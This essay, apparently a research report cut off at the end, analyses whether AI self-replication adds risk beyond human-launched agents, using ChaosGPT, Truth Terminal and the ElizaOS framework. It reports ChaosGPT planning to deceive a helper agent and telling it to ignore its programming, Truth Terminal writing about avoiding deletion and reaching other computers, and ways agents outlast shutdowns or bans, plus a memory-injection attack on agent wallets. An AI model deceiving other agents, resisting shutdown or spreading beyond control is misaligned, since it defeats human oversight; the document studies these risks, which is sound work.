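# AI agents launched by people: does it matter whether a model can copy itself?

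## What launching an agent involves, and what self-replication would add

An autonomous AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop, gives it memory, tools and a goal, and lets it act without anyone approving each step. People have been launching such agents since 2023, on their own computers and on rented servers, sometimes with money for the agent to spend. Over the same years, researchers and AI companies have worried about self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another machine without a person doing the steps. That ability seems to add little if anyone can already download a model and start an agent.

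Whether it does depends on what an agent consists of, and on who supplies each part.

### The parts of an agent

The model is the part of an agent that produces text. Its weights are a file of trained numbers, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose developer has put the file online for anyone to download. The developer cannot switch off the downloaded copies. Hosting sites can remove the file, which deters casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), copies that people already have cannot be recalled. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4, stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and everyone else sends it requests over the internet. The company can close a customer's account, which stops any agent that depends on it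 for its model.

A model on its own answers a question and then stops until it receives another. An agent framework (also called a scaffold or harness) is ordinary software that keeps it going. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their framework sends the model a goal, such as "Set up a Bitcoin wallet", and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action. The framework reads that text, carries out the action (a command on the computer, a step in a web browser, a job for a second agent), adds the outcome to the text the model sees next, and repeats the cycle. In METR's tests, a human overseer watched the loop and could step in. Without the overseer, the system would fit the definition of an AI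 agent in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers systems that plan, adapt and act on their surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

Each agent also has a few small text files that contain its name, instructions and memory. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework that drew a lot of interest in early 2026, one of these files is called SOUL.md. Two agents can share a framework and a model and differ only in these files.

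Many agents also have a crypto wallet, a pair of cryptographic keys that lets its holder receive and send digital money without a bank account. Anyone or anything with the keys can use the wallet, including a program, whereas a bank wants to know which person or company it is dealing with.

### What gets copied, and how large it is

The weights are by far the largest part of an agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters, whose weights took up about 119 gigabytes. The size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used for each, so at two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes and one with 500 billion takes up a terabyte.

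The framework hardly needs copying, because OpenClaw's repository of some 8,000 files is public and a new machine can download and install it with one command. That leaves the agent files, which *Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay about OpenClaw-like agents, puts at around 50 kilobytes. Even if a history and a to-do list bring the total to a megabyte, a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second can upload it in about a second. The 119-gigabyte model would take roughly 26 hours at that speed. Data centres have much faster connections, so transfer time alone doesn't rule out copying the model, but a network administrator could notice a transfer that large.

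The light copy and the heavy copy also differ in how someone can stop them. An agent that copies only its files still needs access to a model, and if that model is closed, the company can stop the original and every copy by shutting down its server. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, mainly tested open models because a replica that relied on a closed OpenAI model would stop working, along with the original, as soon as OpenAI shut down the server. An agent that also copies its weights doesn't depend on the company's server. The essay on OpenClaw-like agents therefore treats the copying of files as the lesser threat and likens it to computer viruses. It adds that a model able to copy out its own weights and run them elsewhere would need to be so capable that a takeover becomes a real risk. But because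 files are easy to copy, the essay predicts that file copying will cause trouble first.

The line between launching and replicating can blur, as an example from the same essay shows. Alice creates an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the new instance. Alice wanted the copy and pays for it, but BobClaw carried out every step. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as the autonomous creation of "a running, separated copy" with the same functionality, on a device that the system can access. "Separated" means that the copy survives if the original goes down. BobClaw's copy would meet that condition, though a ban by the model company would stop both instances if they reach their model through the same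 account.

### Six things a lasting agent needs

Starting an agent takes little work, but keeping one running for months takes more. Someone or something has to provide a model, a computer, and money, start the agent, fix it when it fails, and make further copies.

| Need | When a person launches the agent | When an agent replicates alone |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The launcher downloads open weights or pays for access to a closed model | The agent copies its own weights, downloads public ones, or gets its own account with a model company |
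| A computer | The launcher uses a home machine or rents a server | The agent rents a server or breaks into one |
| Money | The launcher pays the bills or puts money in the agent's wallet | The agent earns it, asks for it or steals it |
| A first start | The launcher installs the framework and gives the command | The parent agent does this on the new machine |
| Upkeep after failures | The launcher restarts the agent and sorts out lapsed accounts | The agent, or another copy, notices the fault and repairs it |
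| Further copies | The launcher repeats the work for each one, or asks the agent to do it | Each copy can make the next |

The right-hand column is close to what Kinniment and colleagues called "autonomous replication and adaptation". In their definition, a system has this ability to the extent that it can, without help, make money, spend it on computing power, install its weights and framework on new systems, improve itself, and recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

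The two columns differ most in how the agent gets a computer. A person can rent one with a credit card. An agent that runs on a closed model needs only a small server, which some hosts provide free, so it might get one even without a person to launch it. An agent that brings a large model along needs a machine with the right graphics processors. If it has no money, it must find one that is reachable and poorly defended, and only a small fraction of servers on the internet qualify. Air and colleagues, who gave their agents the target's address, think this search is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory.

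Whether agents can make money is harder to judge. Agents and their owners have tried prediction markets, gig work, job applications and a great many new crypto tokens. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but that hype is very hard to tell from fact because people are also selling a guide to making money with OpenClaw.

A person starts the first agent whether or not the model can copy itself. Air and colleagues began their longest chain of copies with a single prompt, which a researcher entered. With self-replication, the first agent can then start the second itself.

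Upkeep deserves more attention than it gets. One of METR's twelve test tasks in 2023 was to write a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. Such a script doesn't help with an expired card, a banned account or a model that its developer has withdrawn, and an agent is likely to meet all of those over a year. A launcher who cares about the agent can fix them in an evening. An agent on its own has to notice the problem first, and it can't do that if the problem has stopped it from running.

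Every supplier in the table can cut off what it supplies. A host can shut down the server, a model company can block requests, and a card issuer can stop payment, though stopping payment is less certain with crypto tokens. When a person launches an agent, that person can also cut off its supplies. The police can find the launcher, and the launcher may lose interest.

### Why self-replication became a danger sign

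The idea of self-replicating machines is much older than language models. Pan and colleagues trace it to John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself, and then to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Those principles, which Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed, expressed concern about systems able to replicate and improve themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic later covered self-replication in their safety policies, though both have since ranked it lower, and several international statements list it among the red lines that AI systems must never cross.

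Self-replication matters mainly because a system that copies itself may outlast attempts to stop it. When one agent runs on one server, whoever controls the server controls the agent. Once the agent spreads, someone has to find and disable every copy, and any copy they miss can start spreading again. Air and colleagues write that there is then "no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes the same danger for deployers, in which a population of agents outlives its assigned task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. The organisation may believe it has retired the agents, but others can still trace their actions back to it.

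METR's researchers also worried that self-replication would make potential harm harder to measure. Safety testers try to put an upper limit on the harm a system could do, which is at least conceivable when the system runs on known servers with a known number of users. Kinniment and colleagues argued that if a system can multiply outside human control, testers have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which might use their earnings to make more copies or train better successors. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail become serious.

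Kinniment and colleagues' definition does not require a system to escape from its developer. They left escape out on purpose, because they wanted the limit on risk to hold even if malicious people obtained leaked or stolen weights and trained the model further, closer to the limit of its abilities. So in its best-known version of the danger sign, METR already allowed for a human helper at the start and placed the danger in what came afterwards.

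All of this concerned future systems, and largely still does. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited a laboratory study in which a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers, but judged that the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large".

### The substitution claim

A sceptic might object that because people will launch agents anyway, a model's ability to replicate itself is largely irrelevant to the risk. We can call this the substitution claim. It has a weak form and a strong form, and an argument for one does not support the other.

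The weak form of the claim is that the first agent is the same whether a person or another agent launches it. The main reason to accept it is that nothing in the software depends on who gave the command, so the same weights, framework, agent files and server produce the same program.

A person launching an agent may not have access to the same weights as a model that copies itself. People can download only models that somebody has released or leaked, and the most capable models are closed. If a closed model copied itself off its developer's servers, the copy would be an agent that no outsider could have launched, because the developer can cut off an outsider who rents the model. How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated the lag at under a year on prominent benchmarks.

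The strong form of the claim is that agents launched by people pose the same danger as agents that copy themselves. The main argument is that willing people remove the obstacles that make replication hard. An agent acting on its own initiative would have to want to spread and then get hold of weights and hardware. Agents seem to lack that motive. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as having seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025. A person who wants an agent to spread can supply the motive and the weights, rent the hardware and pass an identity check. No one knows how many such people there are, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malice and a sincere belief that AI systems should be free of human control as possible motives.

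The deliberate case that Air and colleagues have in mind, however, is an AI worm, an agent that a person releases precisely because it can copy itself. The person supplies the motive, but the damage still comes from the agent's ability to replicate. The main doubt about the strong form is therefore about how many agents there could be and whether they could be stopped. Someone who launches agents by hand can add them only as fast as their time and budget allow, and the agents may well fail one by one if that person is arrested or loses interest. Copies that make further copies have neither limit, provided that they can also find machines and money.

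The evidence on that proviso is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They had only two studies, with conflicting results, and considered only systems available up to mid-2025. Air and colleagues produced their chain of copies later, in tests against deliberately vulnerable servers they had set up.

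## ChaosGPT: a person gives an agent the goal of destroying humanity

The substitution claim assumes that some people are willing to launch a dangerous agent. The best-known possible example is an unidentified user who started an agent called ChaosGPT in April 2023 and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The agent got no further than posting on Twitter.

### What the agent did

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, one of the first agent frameworks that anyone could download. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. To run it, a user typed a few commands and supplied a key to OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets programs send requests to the company's models. The user then gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals.

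By default, Auto-GPT waited for the user to approve each action, so it wasn't an autonomous agent in the sense used here. A setting called continuous mode removed this approval step. The Auto-GPT instructions described the mode as "potentially dangerous" and warned that the agent might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise.

Six days after the release, a YouTube channel named ChaosGPT posted a roughly 25-minute video of an agent running in continuous mode. Fox News listed the five goals the user had given it: wipe out humanity, dominate the world, sow chaos, manipulate people to control them, and become immortal. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user also gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". When the program displayed its warning and a prompt to continue, the user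 typed "y", as Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* recounts.

On each pass through the loop, the model had to fill in the same headings, and Futurism quoted an early pass from the video. Under "thoughts", the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Under "reasoning", it wrote that this information would help it plan for destruction, dominance and eventually immortality. Its plan was to search Google, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. Under "criticism", a heading meant for faults in the plan, it wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents. The framework then ran the Google search and gave the model the results for another pass.

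The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961 and the most powerful ever detonated. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the model then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It also started a helper agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do more research. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT's model drew up a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming, but the helper still refused, and the agent went back to searching Google by itself. The Decoder reported that the model also concluded that it should gain power by manipulating people, but only within the law.

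When Vice first reported on the experiment, ChaosGPT's Twitter account had two tweets and 19 followers. It drew more attention afterwards. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet trends, counted over 119,000 views of the video within a week and more than 400 likes for a tweet about eliminating humans. On 9 April, the account began trying to recruit internet personalities. Fox News concluded that the agent's plans had not gone beyond a few tweets. Much of its audience probably came from the press coverage, so even this modest reach depended heavily on people who found the agent funny or alarming.

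One of the agent's five goals was immortality, which gave it a very direct reason to copy itself, but none of these reports describes an attempt. The helper agent doesn't count as a copy, because it was a second conversation with one of OpenAI's models and would have stopped if OpenAI's service had stopped.

### Which model it used, and who could have stopped it

The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, while the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, writes that the developer used GPT-4. The accounts may differ because Auto-GPT normally used GPT-4 for its main loop and GPT-3.5 for summarising files, and had a separate mode for people without access to GPT-4. The Decoder's account is more specific, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the question of control, because both models were closed and the video's description mentioned the official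 API.

Everything the agent needed came from the user or from a company that could withdraw it. OpenAI could have ended the run at any moment by cancelling the user's key, and the user could have ended it by pressing Ctrl+C or not paying. Auto-GPT's developers warned that a full day of development could cost as much as $20 and advised users to set a spending limit with OpenAI. Twitter could have closed the account, which would have left the agent running but without an audience. Vice, The Decoder, Futurism and Fox News mention no intervention by OpenAI, which had little reason to hurry.

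Because the agent relied on OpenAI, it also used models that the company had trained to refuse harmful requests. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, write that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters". That seems only partly right, because although the main model played the destructive character, it also set itself a rule against breaking the law, and the helper refused twice. Such training is still an obstacle, though it is uncertain how strong. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a model will often refuse when a malicious person directs it, but the person can try to jailbreak it by finding a wording that gets round the training.

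### The argument that someone will always do it

Hendrycks and his co-authors use ChaosGPT to support a general argument that when many people can use a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". The outcome depends on the most reckless person, even if almost everyone else is sensible. They expect such reckless people to include some who want to do harm, some who want AI development to go as fast as possible, and some who have grown attached to a chatbot and think it deserves its freedom.

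The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a similar argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023. He observed that people who want to kill on a huge scale are rare and generally lack the means. If someone discovers how to build an AI system capable of catastrophe and the method becomes public, such people would have the means, and one or a few "genocidal humans" would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bengio cited Auto-GPT as proof that people could turn a language model, which has little agency of its own, into a system that pursues goals.

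The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that N people have access, and that each of them, independently of the others, launches a hostile agent with probability p. The chance that one particular person doesn't do it is 1 − p. The chance that nobody does it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one person does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), where pN is the expected number of launches. With a million people and a probability of one in a million, pN is 1 and the chance of at least one launch is about 63%. With three million people it is 95%, and with a hundred thousand it is nearly 10%. The argument still holds if most people would never consider launching such an agent. Differences between people make at least one launch slightly more likely, as long as the average probability stays the same and people still act independently.

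Nobody knows p, the chance that a given person with access to an agent would tell it to destroy humanity, but ChaosGPT gives a rough hint. Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, lists about 178,000 stars for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, some three years after its release. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a poor count of users, and many people may have run the program without leaving one. If 178,000 people had access and p were one in a million, the chance that any of them would set such a goal would be only about 16%. Somebody did so within six days of the release, when the project had presumably reached far fewer people. The share of early users willing to do this was therefore probably well above one in a million. Later frameworks, such as ElizaOS and OpenClaw, have increased the number of people who could do the same.

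The person who launched ChaosGPT started an agent that almost nobody expected to work and posted the recording on YouTube. No one has established whether the person was sincere, but a stunt seems more likely than a plot. People who would launch such an agent believing it could succeed may be thousands of times rarer than people who would launch one they expected to fail, and we can't estimate the difference from a single case in 2023.

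I don't think this refutes the argument, because a sufficiently capable agent could do harm whether or not its launcher was joking. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point when they say that recklessness is as dangerous as malice. The launcher's sincerity matters more for how long the agent keeps running. Someone who launched it for a laugh will probably stop paying after a week, and might press Ctrl+C if the agent did something alarming, whereas someone who meant it will do the upkeep needed to keep the agent running.

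### Independence, ability and success

The formula assumes that people act independently, but in practice they watch the same videos and use the same services. Imitation is the less serious problem for the calculation, because if the first launch inspires ten more, the number of launches rises but the chance of at least one doesn't change.

Shared obstacles matter more. Suppose everyone depends on one company's model, and the company's safeguards have a 90% chance of stopping all hostile agents and a 10% chance of stopping none. If the safeguards fail, each of a million people has a one in 100,000 chance of launching such an agent. Averaged over both possibilities, each person's probability is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one working launch is now about 10%, rather than the 63% given by the simple formula, because the launches would be concentrated in the case where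 the safeguards fail. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend shared controls for the most dangerous systems that allow access only through cloud services and check customers' identities. These controls do much less once people can download the model, and Bengio was already worried in 2023 that any hacker could put their own instructions on top of an open-source one.

According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has tools to do so, such as a way to send emails or cryptocurrency. ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, start other agents and execute code. A skilled human hacker could do a great deal of damage with those tools, but the model did little with them. Its plan for ending humanity began with a web search and an article, and after the helper refused, it went back to searching.

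So an attempt can be likely while a catastrophe remains unlikely. Let q be the probability that a given attempt succeeds. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−pNq), where pN is the expected number of attempts. With one expected attempt and a q of one in a thousand, that chance is 0.1%. With a thousand expected attempts, it rises to 63%. If q is zero, more attempts don't raise the chance at all. ChaosGPT's q was roughly zero. It ran Google searches about the Tsar Bomba, and a thousand people running the same agent on the same model would have got the same kind of result.

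Attempts that use the same model aren't independent either, which can raise the risk as well as lower it. They fail together while the model is weak. But if a new model is good enough to succeed, every willing person with access gets a better chance at about the same time, even if the number of willing people stays the same. Defenders would have better models too, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily mean a higher q. Which side gains more is an open question that can't be answered from the formula. Bengio's version of the argument explicitly depends on a model that didn't exist when he wrote, and he called it fortunate that AI was not yet powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions.

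I think ChaosGPT is good evidence that if a framework is public and cheap, someone will soon give it a hostile goal. It isn't evidence that a capable model with the same goal would be harmless, or that it would succeed, because ChaosGPT only ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a simple loop.

ChaosGPT also gives the strong form of the substitution claim less support than one might expect. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "merely a warning" because it lacked the ability to make long-term plans, hack computers, and "survive and spread". The launcher had supplied a motive, a model, a computer and the money, and had even asked for immortality. But the agent still couldn't survive and spread, and the launcher made no known effort to help it do so.

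## Truth Terminal: an agent that people chose to fund

ChaosGPT depended on one user's money and patience. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began posting on X in June 2024, had more backers. A venture capitalist gave it $50,000, strangers then sent it crypto tokens worth millions of dollars, and the press called it the first AI millionaire. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, still chose which posts went out and held the keys to its wallet.

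### How Ayrey built it

In March 2024, Ayrey set two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from Anthropic, talking to each other with no person taking part. He put the conversations, eventually about 9,000 of them, on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one, the models invented a joke religion around Goatse, an obscene image that people used for shock value on early internet forums. Ayrey then wrote a paper about religions invented by AI, which another instance of Claude helped draft.

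Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he next wanted a clone of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly in his place. He trained a model on his own chats with Claude, but because of a mistake in his code, the training data consisted mostly of exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting model's writing was cruder and more attention-seeking than he had intended. It wrote about not wanting to be deleted and about getting onto other computers, though Pirate Wires describes no attempt to do so.

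The clone ran on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Agnew's interview with Ayrey, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, gives the size as 70 billion parameters. Other accounts agree on the size but differ on the version. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, names Llama 3.1, while ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* names the base model of Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3.1 in late July 2024, when the bot had already been posting for a month, so the bot must have started on an earlier model, though Ayrey may have moved it to 3.1 afterwards. A base model has not yet been trained to act as a polite assistant, so if ChainCatcher is right, Ayrey started without the trained refusals that had hindered ChaosGPT.

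It is less clear how much text he used. Ayrey told Agnew "maybe 500 megabytes", which is roughly 80 million words. The LessWrong reconstruction describes about 500 Backrooms conversations plus the paper. To add up to 500 megabytes, the average conversation would have to be longer than most novels, so either one figure is wrong or the data included a lot of other material. Ayrey said he was alarmed by how easy the training had been.

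Ayrey could have switched the agent off, but Meta could not, and neither could Anthropic, whose model had supplied training text. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that Ayrey controlled the code and could end the project at any moment. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* places the bot on Amazon's cloud servers. If that is right, Amazon could have shut down the machine, but Ayrey could have moved to another host. X could have closed the account. The public can download Llama but not Ayrey's trained version of it. Deleting his files and any backups would therefore have ended this agent, although Llama itself would still have been available.

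### From a grant to a fortune in memecoins

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, followed the account when it had only a few dozen followers. In July 2024, the bot posted that the two of them were discussing whether he might buy and release it. Andreessen asked if a grant would do instead. According to Marlon Ettinger in the Daily Dot, the bot replied with a budget that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". It also asked for a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen agreed, and on 9 July he sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth $50,000.

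According to MDZ, the model made up a bitcoin address when Andreessen asked for one, and a payment sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets, but he could not tell what part, if any, the model played.

The larger sums came from memecoins, crypto tokens based on jokes, with no business behind them, whose price depends on how many people want to buy them. On 10 October 2024, an anonymous person created one called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website for launching such tokens. The bot had been posting about Goatse for months, and it endorsed the token. Another user prompted it to set up a wallet on the Solana blockchain, where GOAT traded, and people began sending it tokens. By 15 October, according to Arkham (2024),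 a company that tracks crypto wallets, the bot held about $656,000 in total, including 1.93 million GOAT worth about $635,000.

Viral posts gave far higher figures because people confused the bot's holdings with the value of all GOAT, which was then over $150 million and later peaked at $1.3 billion. Almost all GOAT belonged to others.

The bot became a millionaire through a second token, Fartcoin, which strangers had also created from its output. Fartcoin's total value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, a later profile of the bot, reports that its holdings peaked at more than $66 million in early 2025, a figure the BBC took from Dune, a service that tracks blockchain transactions. On 21 January, Ayrey and his colleagues sold part of the Fartcoin, 15 million tokens according to CryptoRank, and kept more than $7.4 million worth. CoinGape reported a trade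 at about that time that implies a price of $1.33 per token, so they kept about 5.6 million tokens and had originally held about 20.6 million. Roughly a billion Fartcoin existed, so the peak price was about $2.40, which would have made the original holding worth $49 million. That was probably about three quarters of the bot's total, with GOAT and other gifts making up the rest.

No one could have cashed out that sum at the quoted price, because selling 20 million tokens on the open market would have driven the price down. Ayrey's team therefore sold privately to an anonymous buyer who promised not to disturb the market when reselling. *FARTCOIN Crashes After $25M Sell-Off, Trust in Terminal of Truths Shaken* (Jacob, 2025) values the deal at $25 million and reports that the price plunged anyway. The team used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT, so the fortune still depended on the same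 kind of asset. Solana Compass gives no current total but says the value is far below its peak.

### Who approved the posts and held the keys

When the grant arrived, Ayrey said that the bot wrote its own tweets but that he filtered them before posting, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* also says that he approved the posts around the time of the GOAT boom. In The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, he insisted that the bot wrote all its tweets and that he put no messages of his own into its prompts. His statements don't support the description in The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* of a bot able to post "without human intervention".

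Those statements are compatible, because a person can steer a model without writing any of the text. Ayrey told Agnew that he would "select branches" and work his way towards novelty. The model writes several possible continuations, the person picks the one they like best, and the model continues from there. With three options at each of five steps, there are 243 possible texts, and the person's choices determine which one the public sees.

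Truth Terminal was not an autonomous agent when it became famous, because Ayrey approved its posts. ChaosGPT, which ran in continuous mode, had more freedom to act. Truth Terminal apparently couldn't check its balance when the GOAT gifts arrived, since Ettinger reports that Ayrey was still planning to add that feature.

Ayrey also held the money. In October 2024, he said he managed the wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar body, and would leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions. By December, moving funds required approval from him and other members of a council, according to Solana Compass, which cites TechCrunch. In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to own the bot's wallets and intellectual property, with the power to hire staff, make grants and buy graphics processors. Pirate Wires reports that human custodians help the AI enter into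 contracts through the foundation. Solana Compass calls the foundation the Truth Collective and notes that the project's roadmap still lists the "legal container" as unfinished.

Ayrey's stated aim for 2025 was a "sovereign, independent entity", as quoted in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025), but the foundation spread control from one person to several. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how engineers tried to remove human control altogether. It cites Truth Terminal as an agent that could not prove its autonomy. The engineers built another agent whose account password and wallet key were kept inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

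### Was it an art project?

Protos argues that Andreessen knowingly gave money to a human being, and that both men played up the story of an independent AI for an online audience. Ettinger quotes a sceptic who says that the model hadn't planned anything or manipulated anyone, and that people had coached it into saying silly things, which unrelated people made into a meme. On this reading, Truth Terminal was a human art project in which a model supplied the words.

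Ayrey came closest to answering this in his interview with Agnew. He said he was unsure whether the agent was in the model, in the ideas it spread, or in the bot he operated by selecting branches. He conceded that the project didn't fit neatly into talk about agents, but said the model had persuaded him, through its humour, "to take actions on its behalf".

This accepts most of the sceptics' facts but makes a different claim, about influence. That claim has some support, since Ayrey spent months working for the bot and strangers sent it money because of what it posted. But Ayrey had chosen those posts, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the model's persuasiveness and how much from his selection. A fair test would have needed a second account that published the same model's output unselected, which Ayrey didn't run.

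A launcher who treats an agent as an art project still supplies a model, a server and upkeep, so the agent has less need to copy itself. Ayrey corrected the wallet address, and after attackers took over his personal X account, his team moved the funds to new wallets. When users pestered the bot into promoting their coins, he built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto. He also had a financial reason to keep going, because he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000 in October 2024, though he said he hadn't traded any.

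### Why strangers gave it money, and whether they would again

Truth Terminal asked Andreessen for money, but most of its later income resembled payment for advertising. People who owned a token sent some of it to the bot, hoping it would mention the token and raise the price of what they kept. Ettinger reports that GOAT's price jumped when the bot posted about it.

The gifts cost donors little. The bot's 1.93 million GOAT were about 0.2% of the roughly one billion in existence, so the other holders as a group would have broken even if the bot's attention raised the price by about 0.2%. A single donor needed a larger rise, because everyone else shared the benefit. Someone with ten million tokens who gave away one million would have needed an 11% rise, which is modest for a memecoin. A person who had just created a new token could give some away at almost no cost. None of this required donors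 to believe that the bot was conscious, or even autonomous.

The same arrangement could work for another agent, but probably not on the same scale. Truth Terminal was first. Blockworks argued that buyers picked GOAT out of millions of memecoins because AI models had spent months producing the story behind it. A similar story from a second bot would not be new. Truth Terminal also had early attention from Andreessen, whose posts, Helm writes in The Information, drew people to the account before anyone created the token. The boom also took place in a market that valued Fartcoin at over two billion dollars. Truth Terminal's fortune came mainly from two tokens, although Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans made thousands in its honour.

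An agent doesn't need as much money as Truth Terminal attracted, however. A thousandth of its peak holdings would be $66,000, more than Andreessen's original grant. A launcher who is good at publicity might well raise that much from a few enthusiasts, without a speculative boom. Later projects such as Spore.fun and Conway Automaton instead tried to have agents earn enough to cover their own running costs.

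Gifts are a poor way to fund a growing population of agents, though. A hundred copies of Truth Terminal would post the same jokes to the same audience, and each new copy would make the others less novel. Donors might fund one generously and ignore the other ninety-nine, whether a person or the first agent had launched them.

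## ElizaOS: a framework for launching agents with wallets

Truth Terminal took one person months of work, and Ayrey still approved its posts and managed its money. ElizaOS, which the programmer Shaw Walters and others released in July 2024, is free software that does much of that work. A launcher can use it to start an agent with its own social media account and crypto wallet, and nobody has to approve the agent's posts or payments. Researchers have used it to show how a stranger can steal such an agent's money by sending it a message.

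### The parts of an ElizaOS agent

*Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes a central program, the runtime, and four kinds of parts that the user attaches to it. The character file holds the agent's background, personality and writing style, much as SOUL.md does for an OpenClaw agent. Clients connect the runtime to X, Discord or Telegram. An adapter connects it to a database, which serves as the agent's memory. Plugins add abilities such as browsing the web, transcribing audio or trading on a particular blockchain.

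A plugin can contain several kinds of code. Providers fetch information for the model, such as the time or the contents of the wallet. One built-in provider uses recent messages to calculate how bored the agent should be. Actions do things in the world, such as transferring tokens. Evaluators go through conversations and save facts that the agent may need later.

The launcher also chooses which model the agent uses, such as Llama or a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and can change it later. If a company bans the agent's account, the launcher can enter a different provider and a new key, then restart the same character with the same memories. The ban may stop the agent only for as long as the launcher takes to edit a file.

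ElizaOS does more to connect an agent to other services than to make it more capable. People who launch agents choose it because it already works with X and about a dozen blockchains. The agent's competence depends mainly on the model. Gao and colleagues tested the framework on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. Three Eliza agents that voted on each answer got 19% right, while GPT-4o got 29%.

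### From a post to a payment

Suppose someone replies to an agent on X and suggests that it buy a certain token. The X client passes the reply to the runtime, which puts together a long prompt for the model. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reprints a version of this prompt, which contains the character's biography and sample posts, information from the providers, recent interactions, the current thread and a list of available actions.

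The model sends back a short block of text with the agent's name, a reply to post and the name of an action. If the action is EXECUTE_SWAP, the runtime calls the Solana plugin. TRADE_TOKENS and similar names lead to the same code. In Gao and colleagues' example, the plugin looks up a trust score for the trade and stops if the score is below a minimum. Otherwise, the plugin can sign the transaction with the wallet's private key and send it to the blockchain. The runtime then stores the exchange in the database, where it can become part of a later prompt.

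The model never sees the private key, because only the plugin handles it. Patlan and colleagues found that this separation worked, so a stranger can't talk the model into revealing the key. But the model still decides when the plugin uses the key, and a stranger can try to influence that decision.

Eliza also supports setups in which a person approves steps. A launcher who leaves that out has an autonomous agent in the full sense.

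### What the launcher supplies and what "full control" means

To start an agent, the launcher has to supply:

- a character file
- a key to a model company's service, or a model on the launcher's own hardware
- a computer or rented server that stays on
- accounts on whichever social media platforms the agent will use
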